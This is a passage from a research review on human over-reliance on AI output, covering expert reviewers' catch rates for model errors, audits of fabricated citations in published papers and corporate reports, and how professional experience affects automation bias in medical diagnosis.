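The study also does not establish that the help caused the fall. The researchers collected the judgements for each condition in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. They classified questions using answers that the models gave separately, not the help that raters saw. For two sets of questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping, so some raters may have received worse information than the comparison suggests. On one of these sets, groups with Sonnet's help scored 26.3 points lower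 than groups without it.

Raters' behavior still suggests that they deferred. Sonnet ranked its possible answers, but raters saw them in random order without the ranking. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another option was right, raters who picked one of the options chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so raters mostly had finished work to approve.

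One example shows how reasonable the models' advice could look. A user had asked about the harmful effects of music on hormones, and raters chose between two replies that made the same four points, one of which ended by asking about a film. All three raters who worked alone chose the reply that mentioned the film, as had the original user. Gemini called the mention irrelevant, and all three raters who had its help chose the other reply. The researchers had not shown anyone the earlier conversation, in which the film might have come up, so the raters who followed Gemini had a reasonable argument based on what they could see.

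People and models made different mistakes, so combining their answers could improve accuracy. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of questions. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the raters who worked alone would raise accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried many ways of making that choice automatically, mostly based on confidence. On average, even the best methods did slightly worse than always relying on whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

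### Comparing the results

Three of the studies can be compared directly on how many errors people noticed. For the coding tasks, the table also counts defects that participants recognised but failed to fix, which raises the share noticed from 39% to 45%.

| Study | Reviewers | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 44% | 10% |
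| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python | 45% | Not reported |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 Python programmers | 49% | 26% |

The studies' average catch rates are close together, but probably by coincidence. Rates vary far more within the studies, from 29% to 55% depending on the size of the error in the videos, and from 8% to 75% of defects fixed depending on the coding task. Any of these studies could have had a much higher or lower average with different errors. The programmers judging assertions caught slightly more errors than the video reviewers, but they also rejected correct work more than twice as often, so they were worse at telling correct work from incorrect work.

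The dermatology experiment with CORA is a better comparison for the complementarity study. When CORA was wrong, physicians' accuracy fell by about 18 points after they saw its answer. The equivalent differences in Shi and colleagues' data are 16 points with Sonnet and 14 with Gemini. The physicians knew far more about their subject and were more accurate to begin with, but wrong advice was associated with a similar loss of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the CORA experiment tested the same people before and after advice, while Shi and colleagues compared the votes of different groups.

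EduPanel's planted errors, by contrast, hardly changed anyone's scores. Both the video reviewers and the physicians had first worked alone, so that can't fully explain the difference. Dong and colleagues had warned the video reviewers that the system could be wrong, whereas the physicians' invitations did not mention wrong answers. The video reviewers could also keep their score by doing nothing, while the physicians had to choose again.

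The studies also differ on whether experience helps. Better programmers found more silent defects, but teachers with more years in the classroom were no less influenced by the AI label. The tasks may explain the difference, because finding a silent defect requires skill, while the teachers were given the right answers and needed only to trust them over the grade.

### When the expert's own answer is wrong

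Reviewers can also reject a model's work because they are mistaken themselves. A biology video in the EduPanel study placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, although it happens before meiosis begins. EduPanel detected the error, but all 12 reviewers had accepted the video's explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

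Specialists also make such mistakes in their own fields. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts in theoretical physics to contribute 50 unpublished problems with solutions. A typical problem would take a leading specialist up to about a day. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access and programming tools, gave the right final answer to 49 of them.

At first Astra seemed to have done worse, because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and after the experts corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right. Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that no model solved and whose solution, the researchers acknowledge, involves some play on the wording. So when Astra disagreed with an expert's original solution, the expert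 was usually wrong.

That would be a bad rule for a weaker model. GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, solved only 21 of the same problems under the same conditions, so most of its disagreements with the experts were its own errors. A reviewer whose answer differs from a model's needs some idea of how reliable each of them is on that kind of problem.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physics faculty and graduate researchers re-examined answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. In the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, only four of 152 cases were model errors. In many of the others, the marking software had failed. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because its answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

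Questions written by specialists had serious faults too. In another benchmark, which has 50 problems on the theory of solids and similar materials, some questions had wrong solutions and others left out a necessary assumption. The reviewers repaired 29 problems and removed one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

These checks mostly covered answers that had been marked wrong. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The four cases in 152 therefore show where apparent failures came from, but not how often experts reject correct work or whether a faulty key accepted wrong answers. Chandra and colleagues found the experts' mistakes because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as right and nobody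 would have had a reason to check it again.

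## Errors that reached published papers and reports

Published work shows which errors get past experts when they write and review outside an experiment. In experiments, participants know they are being studied, and researchers often plant the errors. Most errors in published work are hard to count because someone would have to check every claim in every paper. Fabricated citations are easier to count because software can check whether millions of cited works exist.

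Two teams published large audits of fabricated references in May 2026. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, counted 4,046 in biomedical papers published over about three years. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone. Both teams found that the number began to rise steeply around mid-2024. Their totals differ so much mostly because they counted differently.

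### The Lancet audit

Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. The papers were published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. The study covered only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database gives each paper it lists. Software fetched the record for each number and compared it with the title and other details in the reference.

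A mismatch could be a clerical error, so the team filtered the mismatches in stages. They automatically removed those caused by formatting, then used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, to set aside titles that were only shortened or reworded. For example, one reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" probably meant a real paper with a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. They then searched for the remaining works in four databases, including Google Scholar, and counted a work as a fabrication if it appeared in none of them and as a reference error otherwise.

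The 4,046 fabricated references were spread over 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Many news reports mention a twelvefold rise, but that is the rise in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

Three reviewers independently checked 500 entries to measure false positives, and found that the system was right about 91% of the references it had called fabricated. About 360 of the 4,046 are therefore probably not fabrications. That is a tiny share of the 97.1 million references, but it matters for 2023, when there were few fabrications to find. If the false positives were spread evenly over the three years, they would account for more than a third of the 2023 figure, and the true rise would be closer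 to twentyfold.

The team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, and could not tell what had caused the fabrications. Practical Neurology notes that possible causes include deliberate misconduct, paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers) and careless use of AI.

### The estimate of 146,932

Zhao and colleagues measured how the share of untraceable references had changed since before ChatGPT, but did not determine whether any particular reference was fabricated.

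The team started with 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers, taken from three preprint sites (which host papers that have not yet been peer reviewed) and a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central. Software matched 95.1% of the references to a record in two large databases, allowing for small differences in spelling. GPT-4o mini then removed references to non-academic works, such as news articles, and the team extracted the remaining titles again more carefully, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team searched for these in Google Scholar and counted those it still could not find as unmatched.

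Typing errors, odd formatting and obscure journals left some references unmatched long before language models. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, so the researchers treated it as the normal level of clerical and matching errors. They subtracted it from the later share and attributed the rest to hallucination.

| Archive | Main fields | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
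|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The 2025 total of 146,932 is based on the assumption that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. The number for PubMed Central is also scaled up from the sample.

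Real papers that the software failed to find don't bias the estimate as long as such failures are as common now as they were in 2021. If they have become more common, the excess will include the additional failures. In PubMed Central, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in these failures, perhaps because researchers cite more work that databases have not yet indexed, would account for over a third of the excess.

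Still, language models are the most plausible cause of most of the rise. Papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, and so did the arXiv subfields where such writing was more common (a correlation of 0.44). The share of arXiv papers in which unmatched references made up at most a tenth of the list rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which they made up half or more rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that a few bad actors don't explain the rise, and it is consistent with many authors each accepting a few of a chatbot's suggestions.

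### Why the totals differ so much

Topaz and colleagues' Lancet audit covered only biomedicine, but this explains little of the difference, since nearly two-thirds of the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025 are in PubMed Central. They estimate 8,140 in that archive in one month, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. The rates also differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in August 2025 were fabricated, while the Lancet figures imply about 0.013% of the references checked in the last quarter of that year.

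The main reason is probably that the Lancet audit included only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without one and describe them as mostly websites, books and reports, but most invented references would also be in this group.

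The rest of the gap comes from the standard of proof. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if they could not find it in any of four databases, whereas Zhao and colleagues' excess may include some real works. However, both teams accepted some evidence from Google Scholar as proof that a work exists, and Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar increasingly lists works known only from other papers' reference lists. A fabricated reference that several authors have copied can therefore be counted as real.

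A third analysis suggests that the Lancet count is too low. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how the news team of the journal *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, screened just over 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that apparently does not exist, 22 cited only genuine works, and the other 13 were inconclusive.

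Those 65 are about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the Lancet rate for 2025, even though the journalists did not check a few hundred less suspicious publications. At that 1.6% rate, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications would contain an invalid reference. The true number for biomedicine is probably well above the Lancet count, but it is harder to say whether it is as high as Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

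### What moderators, reviewers and editors let through

Every fabricated reference published in a journal got past the paper's authors, and usually past reviewers and an editor too. To measure what share gets past each stage, researchers need to compare papers from before and after that stage. Zhao and colleagues did this for two stages.

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before they appear on the site, but checking reference lists is not part of their job. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accept most submissions, so 78.8% of the fabricated references reached the site.

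To check whether peer review and editing removed fabricated references, the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their later journal versions. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the fabricated references. This is a poor result for the journals that published them, but the figure excludes papers that journals rejected, including any rejected because of their references.

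Some editors check submissions for fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of them. She had begun looking for them only in 2025. The head of Grounded AI said that its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion. However, the company has an interest in publishers screening their submissions, and some of those papers may have been rejected for other reasons. Journals may also reject many of the worst manuscripts and still miss one or two invented references in an otherwise respectable paper.

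In PubMed Central, the top 10% of journals by impact had markedly fewer fabricated references and the bottom 10% had markedly more, but there was no clear trend among the rest.

Publishers rarely correct papers once they are in print. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected, which would mean publishers had acted on about 45, but according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, they had not corrected or retracted any. Most of the affected papers were probably recent, so the low number may partly reflect how slowly journals act. In other cases, nobody had told the publisher about a problem.

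### How specialists came to publish them

Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University. He began the audit after a fabricated reference turned up in one of his own papers. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that Topaz routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers, and that one of these tools inserted the reference. CBS News reports that it passed several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

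"I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," Topaz told Bove. He still missed this one, perhaps because he had asked the tool to tidy the text and had no reason to expect a new source. Neither news report mentions whether he checked the references again after the tool had edited the paper. Authors can easily check their references too early, before they have finished polishing the text.

In a simple test, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for any. A model may be more likely to add citations when editing a draft that already has a reference list, because it has a pattern to continue.

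In another case, a faulty reference was published even though the authors say they checked their references. Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, was notified that a dental journal had published a paper citing him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in *Nature* and gave an identifier that did not lead to it. Brett Duane, a co-author of the dental paper, said that ChatGPT had helped to find references, which the authors had "all independently reviewed and verified". He said that this one had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference to cite Cabanac's preprint.

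Cabanac noticed the error because it involved his own work, just as one of the NASA scientists noticed a mistake in their own name. Other readers had few clues that anything was wrong. Naddaf and Quill examine a reference invented in an experiment with GPT-4o, a supposed 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments. The listed first author studies such treatments, the other listed authors have published with the first, and the volume and page numbers suit the journal. All of this would look familiar to someone who knows the field. Zhao and colleagues found the same tendency on a large scale in arXiv papers, where real researchers named in invented references had 69% more publications than the researchers in comparable genuine references.

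An author can also doubt a reference and still publish it. Retraction Watch (2026), a site that tracks retracted papers, describes a paper that an author named Atallah had worked on for five years. AI tools added invented sources as she refined her drafts. She deleted some and kept others to look up later, in case they were real, but said she then submitted the wrong draft. The reviewers and the journal did not catch the invented sources. This was a failure of record-keeping more than of judgement, though it would look the same as over-reliance in an audit.

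### The KPMG report

Reports by companies do not go through academic peer review. In October 2025, the consulting and accounting firm KPMG published a report on how businesses use AI agents. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined the report the following year and found that only five of its 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

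Most of the other citations were to real sources, but with reworded titles and invented details. Enterprise DNA, a training company's website, puts 28 of the 45 in this group. GPTZero called these fabricated, but the Lancet audit would have counted some of them as reference errors because the underlying work exists. GPTZero attributes the errors to AI because, as quoted in TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, a person would not "consistently paraphrase titles" or mistake topics for authors. This is a reasonable inference, but not proof.

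The report also contained false statements in its main text, which a reference audit would not detect. It described uses of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, the Swiss railways and London's transport authority. All four disputed the claims, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, and the *Financial Times* confirmed the errors. A consultant who knew the subject well might have found the case studies believable, and would have had to ask the organisations to learn that they were wrong.

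According to Enterprise DNA, KPMG removed the report about eight months after publishing it and began an internal investigation. The public record does not show who at the firm had read it or what they had checked.

Readers can catch some errors in such reports without checking an outside source. AB magazine, published for accountants, describes a 2025 report on loyalty schemes that EY Canada recalled in May 2026. The report's summary put the value of all loyalty points worldwide at over $200 billion and that of unused points at $60 billion to $100 billion. A few pages later, the report gave the value of unused points alone as over $200 billion. This contradiction suggests that no one compared the two passages before publication.

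### Court filings

Large law firms have filed false citations in court, even though opposing lawyers check citations and would benefit from finding a false one. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, acknowledged that AI hallucinations had created errors in one of its court filings.

The legal analyst Damien Charlotin keeps a catalogue of court decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated material. Bove reports that it had 1,459 entries by May 2026 and that new cases were arriving at about five a day, up from two or three a month before Charlotin started it a year earlier. Part of this increase may be due to courts and opposing lawyers looking harder for such errors. The catalogue also includes errors by people representing themselves, and it omits false citations that nobody in the case noticed.

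### What researchers say they check

Surveys help explain why so many false references reach publication. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers about their habits as authors and reviewers. Of 94 authors, 39 (41.5%) said they copied BibTeX entries (the text from which software builds a reference list) without checking them. Of the 75 who answered a question about AI-suggested papers, 13 (17.3%) said they cited such papers without reading them.

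The 41.5% is less alarming because copying an entry from a publisher's website is usually safe. Citing an unread paper that a chatbot suggested is riskier. Fewer people admitted to that, though some who do it may have chosen not to say so.

Reviewers did not make up for this. Of the 30 surveyed, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with the 85.3% of fabricated references that survived publication, and with the NASA scientists, who rarely checked citations unaided. Survey respondents seem to have assumed that the references in front of them were fine, even though they knew the problem existed. Of 75 AI users, 31 came across invented citations "often" or "very often", and about three-quarters of respondents thought peer review was poor at catching citation errors.

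Some tools are designed to make checking compulsory. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe CoSLR, a system they built with GPT-4o to help researchers write systematic reviews, which collect and summarise all the studies on a question. Users must approve its search strategy, choose which papers to include, and approve the final report before they can export it. But each approval takes only a click, and nothing in the system can show whether users have read what they approve.

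In late 2025, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes. They then rated how much they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

| Trust without additional checking | Participants |
|---|---|
| Low (1 or 2 out of 5) | 19 (30%) |
| Neutral (3) | 22 (35%) |
| High (4 or 5) | 22 (35%) |

People who expected CoSLR to save them more time also tended to trust it more. Among participants who described themselves as researchers, 30% reported high trust, compared with 43.5% of the others. The groups were too small to show whether the difference was due to chance.

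These opinions about a prototype do not show what anyone would check in a real review. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the approvals they had already given. Islam and colleagues also did not assess how accurate CoSLR's reports were, so we do not know whether high trust was a mistake. Many participants wanted more opportunities to check. About 70% said they wanted more manual control at stages such as choosing and summarising papers, and some asked for clearer links between the text and its sources.

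### Why published errors do not give a catch rate

An audit counts the fabricated references that reached publication. Calculating a catch rate also requires the number that authors, reviewers and editors removed before publication, which almost nobody records.

The rate of invented references in published papers doesn't show how many people caught before publication. Suppose that about a fifth of the references chatbots suggest are invented, as in one experiment with GPT-4o, and that 0.27% of published references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. If chatbots had suggested 1.35% of all references, the published rate would mean that nobody caught any of the invented ones. If chatbots had suggested 13.5%, it would mean that people caught about nine in ten. Both shares are hypothetical, and the audits don't show which is closer to the truth.

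An audit also cannot show how carefully anyone read. An invented reference may reach print because nobody looked it up, because someone mistook a similar paper for it, or because someone had doubts and left it in. Only the first two are clearly over-reliance, and they call for different remedies. The NASA study and the experiments with physicians are better evidence on this point, because researchers could watch what people did or record their answers.

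The audits also did not cover most other kinds of error. Zhao and colleagues think citations of real sources that do not support the claim are more common than citations of invented ones, and harder to detect. No comparable audit has counted such citations, nor has one counted omissions or overstated results. Fabricated references may be a warning sign of these errors, since they were more common in the manuscripts that arXiv rejected. Springer Nature's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that fabricated references more often than not reflect broader problems with a paper. But in a paper like Duane's, a false reference may be the only error, and a paper with an accurate reference list can still misreport the studies it cites.

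### Are fabricated references disappearing?

In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links, carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". There is good evidence that the newest models hallucinate references much less often.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original tests, from 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of its citations were fake. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations when given the same prompts, so Queen and Zou class the finding as "expired".

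Queen and Zou call a finding expired once the effect falls to a fifth of its original size or less. For invented references, the threshold would be about 11% of citations, so "expired" need not mean that the problem is gone. The label also describes the trend across models, and some individual models still invent references. Queen and Zou class errors in niche subjects as weakened rather than expired, and specialists are most likely to ask about those subjects.

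Other tests show uneven progress. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (March 2026) audited ten models and found that improvement depended on which company made the model. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that free and low-cost models are probably not getting better at legal citations. A well-funded laboratory and someone using a free chatbot may therefore get quite different results.

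Neither of the large audits is recent enough to cover the newest models. The Lancet data end in February 2026, when the rate was still rising, and Zhao and colleagues' estimates end in 2025. Papers also take months to write and publish, so those in the audits often reflect models that were a year old or more. If most researchers have since moved to better models, new fabricated references should become less common in papers published from late 2026 onwards. Repeating either audit in 2027 could test this.

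The references already in print will take longer to disappear. Publishers have corrected few of them, and authors who copy from existing reference lists can pass them on without using a language model. Each copy also makes the reference harder to catch, because a search for its title will then find another paper that cites it.

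## Early-career researchers and people working outside their field

People who know little about a subject have less to check a model's answer against. Martin-Boyle and colleagues therefore suggest that plausible errors could particularly affect early-career researchers and people working across disciplines. One NASA scientist in their study asked about the benefits of a safety device during "nominal operation", meaning normal running. The device works only in a crash, which is not normal running, but the model's answer did not account for this. The scientist saw the problem at once, but someone new to the field might not have. Five of the ten scientists worried that statements like this would mislead non-experts.

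All ten participants in the study were experienced and judged answers about their own papers, so it did not test how early-career researchers or people working outside their field would do. The best comparisons come from medicine, where less experienced people usually did worse than experienced ones when the advice was wrong. But most of those experiments used medical images and simulated AI, not text from a language model.

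### Three kinds of experience

"Experience" can mean years of practice, knowledge of the particular subject or familiarity with AI. A chemistry professor who starts reading economics has decades of practice but knows little about the subject. A third-year PhD student may know more about one protein than anyone else in the department. A software developer who uses language models all day may be unable to judge a paragraph about economics or that protein.

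The argument about early-career and cross-disciplinary researchers mainly concerns how well they know the subject. Years of practice only roughly indicate this knowledge, and experiments often can't separate the two, since a radiologist with 15 years in the job has usually also seen more mammograms than a newer colleague.

### Comparisons by years of practice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

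| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. This difference could easily be missed in overall accuracy. If only 2% of suggestions had been wrong, the inexperienced group would have scored 78.5% overall and the very experienced group 81.6%.

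Even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five of them, so the 45.5% figure is imprecise.

Nobody read the mammograms without AI, which is a more basic problem that Diagnostic Imaging mentions. The inexperienced radiologists may have found those 12 cases harder anyway, so some of the gap may reflect skill rather than deference. They followed suggestions that were too high more than the other groups did, but less skilled readers might have overrated the same images on their own.

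*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that included the missing comparison. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With false AI findings |
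|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The groups gave similar ratings without AI, so a difference in skill does not easily explain why the false findings influenced the inexperienced readers so much more. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so one unusually trusting reader could have changed it considerably.

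Other experiments found similar results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, twice the loss for all participants. Correct feedback helped students about as much as it helped everyone else. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports that wrong suggestions about ear infections did not mislead the most experienced physicians. The least experienced physicians improved most with AI support, so they would also have lost the most by ignoring it.

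### Medical students with language models

Studies of students come closer to the situation of a new researcher using a chatbot. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

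Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students who started with the lowest scores gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and people who score badly once tend to score better the next time even without help. No group of students reconsidered the case without the chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from using it.

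The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy had not changed. Students therefore seemed to know that the chatbot had changed their minds, but their ratings did not show whether the change had helped. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias. But they did not test experienced physicians in the same way, who might have been no better at telling good influence from bad.

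In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations lowered students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Among students who saw misleading explanations, confidence did not predict whether an answer was right.

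Students did much better in rheumatology. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial in which students with a language model diagnosed patients more accurately than either students without one or the model alone. Students who copied every answer would only have matched the model, so some must have correctly overruled it or got better answers by asking better questions. Beginners can sometimes improve on what a model does alone, at least when they already know part of the subject.

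### Comparisons by subject knowledge

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared physicians by specialty instead of years of experience. In the experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and short case descriptions. The internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant received correct advice on six cases and incorrect advice on two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI system.

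The accuracy figures below are estimates from the published results.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | About 90% | About 75% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | About 50% | About 38% |
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 17% |

The less specialised physicians missed more errors. But the gap in accuracy between those given right advice and those given wrong advice was about the same for both groups, at 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others. The radiologists did better with wrong advice mainly because they did better with any advice. People who know less about a subject may therefore miss more errors even if they are no more deferential, because they make more mistakes of their own.

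Newcomers to a field may also gain more from good advice than specialists do. In a later experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians only correct advice. Marking the relevant place on the X-ray improved the less specialised physicians' performance by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could have been due to chance. Telling newcomers to distrust a model could reduce this benefit.

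Internal and emergency physicians work in fields close to radiology. An experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, also included people whose jobs were much further from the task. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked three groups of employees to plan and write an article for the company's website, some with a generative AI tool and some without. The groups were web analysts, who write such articles regularly; marketing specialists, who do related work; and technology specialists, such as software developers.

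*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that web analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists planned an article about equally well when they used AI. With AI, the marketing specialists also wrote articles as good as the web analysts', but the technology specialists did not. Interviews suggested that the technology specialists couldn't tell which parts of the AI's draft were good. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". Others shortened the articles too much or deleted calls to action they considered unnecessary.

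Outsiders can therefore make good output worse, as well as accept bad output. Making good output worse is a form of under-reliance, and a warning to be sceptical would not fix it. But the researchers measured the quality of articles, not how many errors people caught. Marketing copy also differs from scientific text, where a claim is more often plainly right or wrong.

### What is known about researchers themselves

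There is little direct evidence on researchers. In Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study, junior researchers often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking them. This fits the argument, but nobody compared the junior researchers with senior ones or counted the errors they missed.

*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026) reports differing advice on using language models in an unfamiliar field, from members of a graduate class who had used them for their own projects. One thought the models were best for writing code and for quickly generating ideas in an unfamiliar subject. Another advised against using them to develop ideas for open problems in a field the user didn't know, because the user couldn't examine the output critically. The two views are compatible if the first person plans to check the ideas later with someone who knows the field.

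*Adapting to LLMs* (2025) found that, before language models, 15% of papers by authors it classes as outsiders were transdisciplinary, compared with 32% of their papers involving language models. For insiders, the share rose from 19% to 29%. This suggests that more researchers are working across fields, but it is not evidence that they miss more errors when they do.

The argument's first step, that judging an answer takes subject knowledge, has reasonable support. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's evaluation of output depended heavily on their knowledge of the subject. Their ratings of how well they monitored their own thinking did not reliably predict how much they trusted the output. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) similarly argues that novices in machine learning struggle to ask good questions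 and verify the answers, so a model that agrees with their misconceptions is especially harmful to them. That study focused on novices, so it can't show how much better experts would do.

Applying findings about physicians reading images to researchers reading a model's text is an inference. Nobody seems to have given the same flawed literature summary to specialists, new PhD students in the field, and established researchers from another discipline. Such an experiment would also help separate the effects of years of practice from those of subject knowledge.

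Judging by the NASA study, the gap between these readers is probably small for false citation details and much larger for omissions and misinterpretations.

The group that misses the most errors may not be at the greatest risk, because risk also depends on how often people use a model, what they use it for and who reads the work afterwards. A PhD student may have a supervisor who knows the subject, while a professor working in another field may have nobody to check the work. Fabricated references in papers by early-career teams are inconclusive evidence, because they could reflect heavier use of AI rather than less careful checking.

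### When experience and training fail to protect

In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall. But no characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Some physicians with high overall accuracy misdiagnosed every case in which they received wrong advice.

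The radiologists' opinions of the advice did little to protect them from its errors. They rated wrong advice about a point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists also thought less of advice labeled as coming from AI. But the label did not significantly affect their accuracy, so their lower opinion of AI did not seem to stop them from following it.

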